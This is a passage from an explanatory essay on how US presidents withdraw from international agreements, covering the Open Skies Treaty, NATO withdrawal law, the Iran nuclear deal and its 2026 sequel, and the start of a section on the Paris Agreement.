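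American complaints about Russia went back to at least 2011. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. It banned flights within 10 kilometers of parts of its border with Georgia, and in September 2019 it refused a flight over a military exercise. It also offered a refueling airfield in Crimea, which American officials considered an attempt to win acceptance of its seizure of the peninsula. Some American officers also said Russia benefited more from the flights than the United States did. Russia denied breaking the treaty.

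These restrictions defeated part of the treaty's purpose, but they did not give Russia a new weapon, as the INF violation had. That may be why the allies were much less willing to support this exit. Maas, the German foreign minister, called the withdrawal wrong and said Germany would stay in the treaty. The treaty also had some Republican support. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska, where the Air Force based its treaty aircraft, had praised it in 2018 for improving transparency and stability.

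Leaving the treaty would end Russian flights over American territory, but not over American bases in Europe. Twenty-one Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee pointed out in May 2020 that more than 35,000 American troops were stationed in countries that Russia could still photograph. That August, a Russian flight over Germany passed over the American air base at Ramstein.

### The 120-day rule

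The Open Skies Treaty was easier to leave than the ABM or INF Treaty. It required the same six months' notice but had no supreme-interests clause, so a member did not have to cite extraordinary events. In 2019 the House of Representatives tried to make leaving harder through its version of the annual defense bill, which would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on a withdrawal unless the secretaries of state and defense certified either that Russia was in material breach and every other member agreed, or that leaving served national security and the other members had been consulted.

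The Justice Department objected that this was unconstitutional, and House and Senate negotiators agreed on a milder provision. Section 1234(a) of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 required the two secretaries to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal under the treaty. They had to state that withdrawal was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the treaty's other members. The section gave Congress four months to hold hearings or pass another law, but did not require a vote on withdrawal.

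Trump signed the act on 20 December 2019. In his signing statement, he said he would treat such provisions as applying only when advance notice was feasible and consistent with his exclusive constitutional powers.

On 22 May 2020, Secretaries Pompeo and Esper told Congress that withdrawal was in the national interest and that they had consulted the other members. They also said the president had decided against waiting another 120 days because doing so would be contrary to national security. The United States gave notice to the treaty's members the same day. The later legal opinion does not explain what harm the delay would have done.

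The delay would, however, have changed who was president when the exit took effect:

| Step | What happened | With the 120-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | 22 May 2020 | 22 May 2020 |
| Notice to treaty members | 22 May 2020 | 19 September 2020 |
| Presidential election | 3 November 2020 | 3 November 2020 |
| Exit takes effect | 22 November 2020 | 19 March 2021 |
| Inauguration of President Biden | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2021 |

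If the administration had obeyed the law, Biden would have had two months to cancel the withdrawal. To leave the treaty legally before the inauguration, the administration would have had to notify Congress by late March 2020.

Congress did little about the withdrawal. The House put a statement in its next defense bill that the withdrawal had not complied with the law, but the statement was not enacted. After the exit, two senior House Democrats accused Trump of deliberately breaking the law (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*). Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, had suggested that the remaining members suspend the treaty one minute before midnight on 21 November, so that Biden would have a chance to revoke the American withdrawal before it took effect. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed this, but the members did not suspend the treaty.

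### How presidents acquired the power to leave

The Constitution has no rule for ending treaties, and the law professor Curtis Bradley has studied how later practice filled the gap. He told Goldsmith in *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?* that the framers may not have thought about withdrawal, since the country then had only seven treaties and no plans to leave any.

For most of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress ended treaties together. Congress would authorize or direct a president to give notice, or approve a notice he had already given. In 1846, for example, it authorized President Polk to end an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory. The first clear case of a president acting alone came in 1899, when the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. Acting alone became common under Franklin Roosevelt and later became the normal practice.

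Bradley argues that long practice accepted by both branches can settle questions the Constitution's text leaves open. Lawyers call this historical gloss, and the Supreme Court often relies on it in disputes between presidents and Congress. The argument is weaker here because most of the treaties that presidents ended alone were minor and Congress had no reason to object. At a meeting of legal experts described in Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), one participant said that a frequently cited State Department list of such exits consists largely of old naturalization agreements. The executive ended these in consultation with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, after court rulings made them unenforceable.

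The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the question in 1979, in *Goldwater v. Carter*. President Carter had decided to recognize the government in Beijing and end the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan, using the treaty's exit clause. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial court ruled that Carter needed Congress's approval, and an appeals court ruled that in the circumstances he did not.

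The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices, in an opinion by William Rehnquist, called the matter a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to resolve. Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the case was premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. If it had, he said, the Court would have a duty to decide. Only William Brennan addressed the merits, and he sided with Carter based on the president's power to recognize foreign governments, not a general power to end treaties.

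*Goldwater* is therefore weak authority for the claim that presidents may withdraw from treaties without Congress. Its practical effect was much stronger, because no court stopped the treaty with Taiwan from ending. Powell's opinion also left open what would happen if Congress passed a law before a withdrawal, as it did in 2019.

### The case against the 120-day rule

The Office of Legal Counsel began with the powers the Constitution gives the president, which include the executive power, the power to negotiate treaties and the job of dealing with foreign governments. Even after the Senate consents to a treaty, the president decides whether to ratify it. The office concluded that using an exit clause is part of carrying out a treaty and is also up to the president. Most scholars accept that the president can use an exit clause when Congress has not legislated, though some argue that ending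 a treaty should require the same consent as making it.

The office then had to show that the power is exclusive, meaning that Congress cannot limit it even by law. It relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed on their passports as their place of birth. The Court held that only the president can recognize foreign states, partly because the country must "speak with one voice." The office reasoned that the country also needs one voice on leaving treaties.

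The comparison has several problems. A president can recognize a government alone but needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty, so Congress is involved from the start. Bradley adds that nineteenth-century presidents insisted that only they could recognize governments, but for the country's first hundred years presidents seem to have thought they needed Congress to end a treaty. In *Zivotofsky*, the Court refused to accept that the president has exclusive authority over diplomacy in general. The passport law in that case also forced the government to contradict its own position on Jerusalem, and the Congressional Research Service doubted in 2021 that merely delaying a message is equivalent to that.

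The office's earlier advice is also in tension with its claim that the president's power to withdraw is exclusive. In 2018 it advised that the president could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, in large part because Congress had approved the agreement without limiting its exit procedure. As Bradley points out, that reasoning would have been unnecessary if Congress had no power to set limits. The exclusive claim does predate 2020, although critics sometimes suggest otherwise. The office had objected on similar grounds to a Senate proposal in 1979 and a bill in 1988, neither of which passed.

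The office next considered whether it could read section 1234(a) to avoid the conflict. The section placed its duty on the two secretaries, not the president, so perhaps they only had to give Congress as much warning as the president allowed. The office rejected this reading because a president must see that subordinates obey the law. The office treated the duty as a command that the United States stay in the treaty for four more months, against the president's judgment.

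The office acknowledged that Congress has authority over war, foreign trade, foreign aid and immigration, but argued that section 1234(a) used none of these powers and only regulated the president's communications with other governments. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the office, replied in *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* (Executive Functions, 2024) that it had overlooked the clause that lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out any federal power, including the power to make treaties.

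Finally, the office argued from history that no treaty had ever remained in force because Congress insisted on it against a president's wishes. No one has shown otherwise, but Congress had apparently never before passed a law to prevent or delay an exit, so the history is weak evidence about who should prevail. When Congress ordered presidents to leave agreements, they complied in 1883 and 1915, but Hayes refused in 1879 and Wilson refused in 1920. In 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto to require the end of an aviation agreement with South Africa, and his administration complied despite its constitutional objections.

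There is a strong argument that presidents can leave treaties when Congress is silent, but a much weaker one that Congress can never restrict them. The 120-day rule was also a mild restriction, since it left the final decision with the president. These points did not help Congress in 2020, because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions bind the executive branch unless a later administration withdraws them, and no court ruled on this one. The office advised Trump to observe the waiting period as a courtesy if doing so suited his diplomacy, and he decided it did not.

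### Why Biden did not rejoin

As a candidate, Biden condemned the withdrawal, but by December 2020 he had not promised to reverse it. In May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not seek to rejoin, saying that Russia had done nothing to return to compliance and citing Russia's recent conduct toward Ukraine.

Returning would have been difficult in any case. Reif and Bugos thought it unclear whether and how Biden could rejoin. On one view, a new president could still rely on the Senate's 1993 consent, but nobody had tested this for a treaty of this kind. If Biden needed new consent, he would have had to win at least 17 Republican votes in an evenly divided Senate. By contrast, he rejoined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote. The Trump administration had also begun to dispose of the two aircraft used for U.S. treaty flights, and the Air Force had canceled their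 replacement in July 2020.

In November 2020 Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov set two conditions for Russia to stay in the treaty. The remaining members had to guarantee in writing that they would allow flights over American bases on their territory and would not pass images of Russia to the United States. The second demand had some basis, because the treaty already restricted its images to members, but Lavrov was asking NATO countries to withhold them from their main ally. In January 2021 Russia announced that it had not received the guarantees and would begin to withdraw. Putin signed the withdrawal law in June, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

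Russia might have stayed in the treaty if the United States had. After the American exit, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, only over American allies and the other members. It also worried that images collected under the treaty would still reach Washington. But Russia had been restricting flights for years and invaded Ukraine two months after it left, so it may not have wanted observation aircraft overhead for much longer. The treaty continued without either country, but the remaining members lost the flights over Russia, which had been the main attraction for many of them.

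### A stronger law: leaving NATO

Congress went much further in 2023. Section 1250A of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2024 states that the president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. Its lead sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and now Trump's secretary of state. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes it as apparently the first law to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty.

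The law, passed as a precaution, became directly relevant in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Many allies declined to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and some, reportedly including Spain, France and Italy, restricted American use of their bases or airspace. In March Trump said he was considering leaving NATO and did not need approval from Congress (Aris, 2026, *Trump floats Nato exit, says he does not need Congress approval*). On 1 April he told reporters he was "absolutely" considering it, and a week later his press secretary confirmed that he had discussed the idea.

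Asked about NATO that spring, Rubio told Fox News that its value to the United States was "ultimately" a decision for the president, according to Good Morning America (2026). As a senator, he had said his law would ensure that no president could leave NATO without the Senate's consent. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, told the Washington Examiner that the president could not make such a decision alone.

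These were answers to reporters, not worked-out legal positions. The executive branch's formal reasoning remained the Open Skies opinion, which the Justice Department had not withdrawn as of February 2026. If Congress cannot impose a four-month delay, it presumably cannot impose a ban on withdrawal. Senior officials told Raufoglu in October that there were "no plans" to abandon NATO allies or to focus on leaving the alliance, according to *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (2026).

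A court hearing a case about section 1250A would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in the case that stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when it conflicts with a law, and that the president can then win only if Congress has no authority over the subject. Bradley thinks Trump would fail that test. Goldsmith largely agrees on the law, but notes that the Supreme Court has upheld exclusive presidential powers in two recent cases without seeming to treat the burden as especially heavy. The Biden administration debated whether to question the NATO provision's constitutionality and chose to say nothing. That may help the law's defenders, because a court could take the silence as a sign that the executive had accepted the provision.

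Powell's objection in *Goldwater* would no longer apply, because Congress has now acted, and since 2012 the Supreme Court has been less willing to call a dispute over a law's validity a political question. The bigger obstacle to a lawsuit is standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury of their own. The general public cannot sue over a withdrawal from an alliance, and individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. An early version of section 1250A included a way for either house to authorize a lawsuit, but negotiators dropped it to save the rest of the provision.

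The experts at Brookings looked for other plaintiffs. They suggested Americans who work directly for NATO and would lose their jobs, perhaps fewer than 100 people, as well as defense contractors and public bodies in Virginia that have contracts with a NATO command. They also discussed whether 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, could sue, but the senators would have to argue that the part of section 1250A allowing exit by an ordinary act of Congress is itself unconstitutional. The North Atlantic Treaty requires a year's notice, which would give plaintiffs some time. Goldsmith predicted in 2024 that Trump would "probably get away with it," because his lawyers would approve and the courts might never reach the merits.

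A bipartisan bill introduced in September 2026, the NATO Shield Act, is meant to address this weakness. It would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering a withdrawal, end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and speed up court review. But a plaintiff would still need standing, a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot remove.

No such law can make a president defend an ally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) points out that the alliance works only if its members and enemies believe it will act, and a president can damage that belief without giving notice of withdrawal. One participant at the Brookings meeting reported, based on recent conversations in Europe, that governments there worried less about a formal exit than about the United States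 leaving posts empty, blocking decisions or obstructing a response to a Russian attack. The treaty requires very little of the United States in peacetime, so a president could obey a court order to remain a member and still do most of these things.

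## Promises without legal force: the Iran nuclear deal

Unlike the three arms treaties, the Iran nuclear deal had neither the Senate's consent nor a withdrawal clause, so President Trump could end American participation at once on 8 May 2018. Iran later asked for a guarantee that no president would withdraw again, and American negotiators said they could not give one.

### Nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief

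Iran reached the deal on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The six governments mainly wanted to limit Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The same centrifuges can produce both. Because the early stages of enrichment take the most effort, a country that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has already done most of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

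Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, disabled a reactor that could have made plutonium, and accepted close monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

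In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. The United States mostly kept its primary sanctions, which stop Americans from trading with Iran. The American relief covered secondary sanctions, which cut foreign companies off from American banks and markets if they trade with Iran. Obama stopped applying the nuclear-related secondary sanctions on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first obligations.

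Obama could cancel his own executive orders, but he could only waive the sanctions that Congress had written into law. The president had to renew those waivers every 120 or 180 days. Obama's administration promised that the United States would ask Congress to repeal the laws, but not until 2023.

The Iran deal was unusually easy to leave because a president had to act several times a year to keep it going. President Bush, by contrast, had to take a deliberate step to end the ABM Treaty. Iran could not reverse its side of the deal as quickly, since it had shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor's core with concrete.

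### Why Obama did not ask for a treaty

Obama did not have the votes for a treaty. Republicans held 54 of the Senate's 100 seats in 2015, and nearly all of them opposed the deal. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible."

Obama administration officials also defended the nonbinding form on its merits. They argued that the deal depended on inspections and the threat of renewed sanctions, which would work equally well without a legal obligation, and that the United States would be freer to respond if Iran cheated. The nonbinding form also left the United States free to withdraw even if Iran complied. In November 2015 the State Department told Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it.

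On 9 March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter organized by Tom Cotton of Arkansas that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen." Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and said that revoking a deal this way would violate international law. The next president did withdraw, as the senators had warned. Their letter was also partly a threat, because it came from members of the party most likely to carry it out.

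Congress responded with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25. The act requires the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days, and normally gives Congress 30 days to vote on a resolution of disapproval. The president cannot waive statutory sanctions on Iran in the meantime.

The review act gave Congress a vote, but instead of requiring supporters to win two thirds of the Senate, as a treaty does, it left opponents of the Iran deal needing two thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. The resolution of disapproval never reached the president. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to proceed to a final vote on it, two fewer than the 60 required, while the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal. The deal went ahead lawfully with majorities of both houses opposed to it,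 and so with less support than any of the three treaties had at the start.

### The exit of 8 May 2018

Trump had campaigned against the deal but kept renewing the waivers during his first year in office. The review act also required him to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had given up. In October 2017 he refused to certify that the relief was proportionate. In January 2018 he renewed the waivers for what he said was the last time, and told the European parties to fix the deal's flaws. Negotiators from Britain, France and Germany made some progress with the Americans on missiles and inspections but could not agree on how to handle the deal's expiry dates.

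Trump announced the exit four days before the next waiver was due. He objected that key limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. He also cited documents on Iran's past weapons work that Israel had recently taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The United States restored its sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

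The next day the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Twice in 2016 Iran had slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and both times it had corrected this. In April Pompeo, then Trump's nominee for secretary of state, had told senators that he had seen no evidence of a violation. The United States had accused Russia of violations for four years before leaving the INF Treaty, but there was no comparable finding against Iran under the 2015 deal.

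The leaders of Britain, France and Germany expressed regret and said they would keep to the deal, as did Russia and China. The European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, and the three European governments set up a special payment channel for trade with Iran, which handled its first transaction only in March 2020. Large companies such as the French oil firm Total pulled out of Iran because they risked losing access to American banks. Iran lost most of what it had bargained for, even though five of the six governments stayed in the deal.

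### The case for leaving and the case against

The best argument for leaving the deal was that its limit on enrichment would end in 2031, after which Iran could build a large program without breaking the deal. Obama himself had said in 2015 that the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero in the deal's later years. By then Iran would also have had more than a decade of oil income and foreign investment. Opponents concluded that the United States should press for better terms while sanctions could still do serious damage.

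They also doubted that Iran's compliance meant much, since a country can keep within a limit on centrifuges and still want a bomb. The documents from Tehran suggested that Iran had hidden the extent of its weapons work before 2003 and kept the records for possible future use. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared, and in June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligation to account for nuclear material.

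It is hard to justify leaving the deal on the grounds that some of its limits would have lapsed later, because leaving removed the limits at once. A government worried about limits expiring in 2031 could have stayed in the deal and used the remaining years to negotiate a longer one. *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, by the Arms Control Association, calls the exit a warning against abandoning an effective agreement without a viable alternative.

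Supporters of the exit answer that the sanctions badly hurt Iran's economy and that President Biden enforced them too loosely. Iran took its largest steps in enrichment only after Trump had lost the 2020 election. But Trump did not get a better deal in two and a half years of restored sanctions. The complaint about expiry dates was serious. Leaving did not solve that problem, and it brought about, roughly ten years sooner, the situation that supporters of the exit feared.

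### Did the deal or the United Nations bind the United States?

Zarif's claim that revoking the deal would violate international law had little support in the deal itself. Its text described each side's steps as "voluntary measures," and no government signed or ratified it. United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, gave Iran a stronger argument, because UN members must carry out the Council's decisions.

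The dispute was over the resolution's wording. The resolution "decides" to end earlier United Nations sanctions on Iran and to create a procedure for restoring them, and lawyers agree that those parts bind everyone. But it only "calls upon" governments to support the deal and avoid undermining it. Lawyers usually read that phrase as a request, and if it is one, the United States broke no legal obligation by restoring its own sanctions.

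Iran could point to a 1971 opinion in which the International Court of Justice treated a paragraph beginning "calls upon," about South Africa's occupation of Namibia, as binding. The Court said that whether a paragraph binds depends on the resolution's wording and circumstances. The wording of Resolution 2231 favors the American reading that "calls upon" is not binding, since the Security Council used "decides" elsewhere in the same document. Russia had also relied on that reading to defend Iran. The resolution called upon Iran not to test missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and when Iran tested missiles in 2016, Russia's ambassador argued that nobody can legally violate a call.

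The United States probably broke no binding rule by leaving the deal. But it had committed not to reimpose the nuclear sanctions while Iran complied, and it did not use the deal's procedure for complaints. Strictly speaking, its exit was therefore closer to a breach than to a withdrawal, though no court could enforce the commitment.

In July 2018 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a different agreement, a friendship treaty that the two countries had signed in 1955. On 3 October the Court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to Iran's imports of food, medicine and aircraft safety equipment. The United States announced the same day that it would end the friendship treaty too.

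In 2020 the Trump administration tried to restore United Nations sanctions under Resolution 2231, arguing that it had the right to do so because the resolution still listed the United States as a participant in the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, most of them because the United States had left the deal, and the Council took no action.

### How Iran responded

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the American exit, while it waited to see whether Europe could make up for the lost trade. On 8 May 2019, shortly after the United States moved to stop all Iranian oil exports, Iran announced that it would begin to exceed the limits. It cited a passage in the deal in which it had reserved the right to stop complying if sanctions returned.

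| Date | What Iran did | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriched uranium to about 4.5 percent | 3.67 percent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2021 | Enriched uranium to 20 percent | 3.67 percent |
| April 2021 | Enriched uranium to 60 percent | 3.67 percent |
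| June 2025 | Held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent | None above 3.67 percent |

The last figure comes from the IAEA, according to PBS News. By the agency's rule of thumb, that much uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

The American exit doesn't explain every step Iran took. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent after assassins killed the country's leading nuclear weapons scientist in November 2020, and the move to 60 percent followed sabotage at its main enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. But each of these responses would have violated the 2015 limits, and Iran would have had much more to lose if it had still been receiving sanctions relief.

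### The demand for a guarantee

Biden wanted to restore the deal, and indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again. American negotiators said Biden could speak only for his own administration, because the deal was a political commitment and he had no legal power to bind his successors.

No legal instrument available to Biden could have given Iran what it was asking for. He had no prospect of winning the Republican votes he would have needed for a treaty, and even if he had won them, a later president could have left the treaty without asking Congress, as Bush had left the ABM Treaty. Repealing the sanctions laws would have given Iran somewhat more protection, since a later president could not have revived them by letting a waiver lapse. But that president could still have declared a national emergency and imposed new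 sanctions by executive order.

The negotiators therefore looked for substitutes. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress, or at least its leaders, make a political statement supporting the agreement. Such a statement would have been no more binding than Biden's word, and Congress was unlikely to make one because many members opposed the deal.

Other ideas would have made a second American exit less damaging to Iran or worse for the United States. Iran wanted to store its advanced centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them, so that it could restart enrichment quickly if the United States left. It also wanted time to check that banks and oil buyers were returning before completing its own steps. Negotiators reportedly discussed letting foreign companies continue their business in Iran for two and a half years after an American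 exit.

These substitutes addressed Iran's problem more directly than a written pledge would have, but they made the deal worse for the other side. Centrifuges in storage protect Iran if the other side leaves, but they also shorten the time Iran needs to make a bomb, which the deal was supposed to lengthen. A government that expects the other party to leave wants to give up less at the start, so the other party gets less from staying.

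The European Union circulated what it called a final text in August 2022, and the talks stalled the following month. The missing guarantee was only one of the obstacles. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close its investigation into the undeclared sites, and it had demanded for months that the United States stop listing the Revolutionary Guard, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, as a terrorist organization. The 2018 exit made the bargaining harder, but the two sides might have failed to agree even without it.

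### The return of UN sanctions and two wars

Trump opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that enrichment to 3.67 percent might be acceptable, the same limit as in the deal Trump had left, according to PBS News. American officials then went back to demanding no enrichment at all. On 13 June, two days before another round of talks, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites. Iran later said that the attacks had halted all its enrichment. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors could not check what had happened to the enriched uranium.

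On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began the procedure in Resolution 2231 for restoring United Nations sanctions, citing Iran's violations of the nuclear limits. They offered to delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, and any permanent member could veto such a vote. Russia and China therefore could not block the sanctions, which returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognize them.

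The 2015 deal included an automatic penalty for Iranian violations, which worked ten years later, but no equivalent penalty for an American violation. Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, which eventually gave the Europeans grounds to restore the sanctions.

Talks resumed in February 2026. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that the Americans wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium under terms that would never expire. Iran refused permanent limits but offered to pause enrichment for some years or lower it to 1.5 percent. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, people familiar with Iran's proposal of 26 February said it also included broad IAEA oversight and a promise not to stockpile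 enriched uranium gas. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The United States had twice gone to war with Iran while negotiations were under way, so Iran now wanted more than protection against renewed sanctions. Its wartime proposals asked for guarantees against further attacks as well as sanctions relief.

### The memorandum of June 2026

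On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding that Pakistan had helped broker. It declared an immediate and permanent end to the fighting and gave the two sides 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate a final deal. Iran promised to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and the United States promised to lift its naval blockade. Iran also repeated its pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its enriched uranium or deal with it in some other agreed way.

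The memorandum waived some sanctions but did not end any. It called for the Treasury to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately, according to the text reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). The United States also promised to "terminate all types of sanctions," but only on a schedule that the final deal would set. Trump could not have fully kept that second promise alone. He could revoke sanctions imposed by executive order, but ending those set by statute would generally require a vote in Congress or a formal finding that Iran had changed its conduct, for example by ceasing to support terrorism.

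Several provisions seem to respond to the US withdrawal in 2018. Iran did not have to begin talks on the final deal until the United States had started to allow oil sales and release frozen Iranian funds, and the talks depended on those measures continuing. The two governments would set up a body to monitor compliance. A binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal, which might avoid the old argument over whether "calls upon" creates a legal obligation.

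A binding Security Council resolution would improve Iran's position if it clearly required the United States to maintain sanctions relief. A later president who restored the sanctions would then be breaking international law, and other governments would have firmer grounds for refusing to cooperate. But the resolution would not stop the president, because American courts do not normally enforce Security Council resolutions against presidents, and the United States could veto any attempt by the Council to punish it.

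Trump also appeared to drop the demand for terms that never expire. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that Trump suggested to The New York Times that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment. This would be stricter than the 2015 deal's 15-year cap on enrichment, but it would also expire.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to review the agreement. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) quotes Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Tim Kaine as saying that the 2015 review act required the administration to submit any nuclear deal to Congress. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said lawmakers would have to vote on the final deal if the negotiators wanted "something other than a political agreement."

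It was less clear whether the administration had to submit the memorandum itself, since both governments said it left the nuclear questions for later. The review act covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program under which the United States commits to act, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. The memorandum dealt with enriched uranium and promised sanctions waivers, so it seems to fit that description. If it does, the president could not lawfully waive the sanctions laws until the review was over. The Treasury nevertheless authorized oil sales within days.

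That authorization was supposed to last until 21 August. In late June the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. After further attacks on shipping, the Treasury revoked the authorization on 7 July, 15 days after issuing it, and gave buyers until 17 July to wind up their purchases, according to Argus Media's *US revokes authorization to buy Iranian oil* (2026). The next day, as the two countries exchanged strikes, Trump said of the memorandum, "As far as I'm concerned, it's over," according to bne IntelliNews' *US-Iran ceasefire 'over', Trump says after fresh strikes* (2026).

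This reversal differed from the one in 2018 because Iran had probably violated the memorandum first. Boot's *Trump's Iran Deal Has Collapsed, Leaving the U.S. With Few Good Options* attributes the collapse to Iran's attacks on merchant ships. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* says that both countries violated the ceasefire during the 60 days. The case offers little evidence about whether American promises survive a change of president, since the same president made and abandoned this one within a month. It does show that a waiver offers little protection, since an oil buyer who had trusted the Treasury's date of 21 August would have been wrong by six weeks.

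The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an extension. Qatar later hosted more talks, and Reuters' *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026) reported on 2 November that a new draft was in circulation. The next day the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed an Arabic newspaper's report that Washington had accepted it (*US Approves Draft Agreement With Iran Presented by Qatari Mediators*). Iran's state broadcaster said that the two sides had agreed on nothing new, according to RIA Novosti's *В Иране высказались о соглашении с США* (2026). The official who described the draft to Reuters gave no details of its terms, including whether it would end American sanctions or only waive them again.

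## Leaving, rejoining and leaving again: the Paris Agreement

The Obama administration concluded the Paris Agreement five months after the Iran nuclear deal, also without asking the Senate for a vote. Unlike that deal, the Paris Agreement binds its parties under international law and has its own rules for leaving. The United States joined it in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It is also due to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the older treaty on which the Paris Agreement depends, which could make a second return much harder than the first.

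### What the agreement requires

The Paris Agreement's goal is to hold global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party decides how much to cut its own emissions and sets this out in a plan called a "nationally determined contribution."

The Paris Agreement's binding duties are mostly procedural. Each party "shall" submit a new plan every five years, pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report its emissions and progress. Developed countries must also help developing countries pay for climate measures. The wording on targets is softer, since developed countries "should," rather than "shall," set targets that cover their whole economies. A party that tries to meet its target and fails has not broken the agreement, and one that does break it faces only an expert committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive."

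Obama could more easily join without the Senate because the targets were not binding. During the negotiations, Bodansky (2015) wrote in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* that a president would be on fairly firm legal ground if the agreement was mainly procedural, could be carried out under existing law, and elaborated the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Senate had consented to that convention, the 1992 treaty under which governments hold their annual climate talks.

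Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, says in Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) that Obama treated the Paris Agreement as imposing no binding legal obligations on the United States. That is true of the agreement's targets, but its reporting duties are binding.

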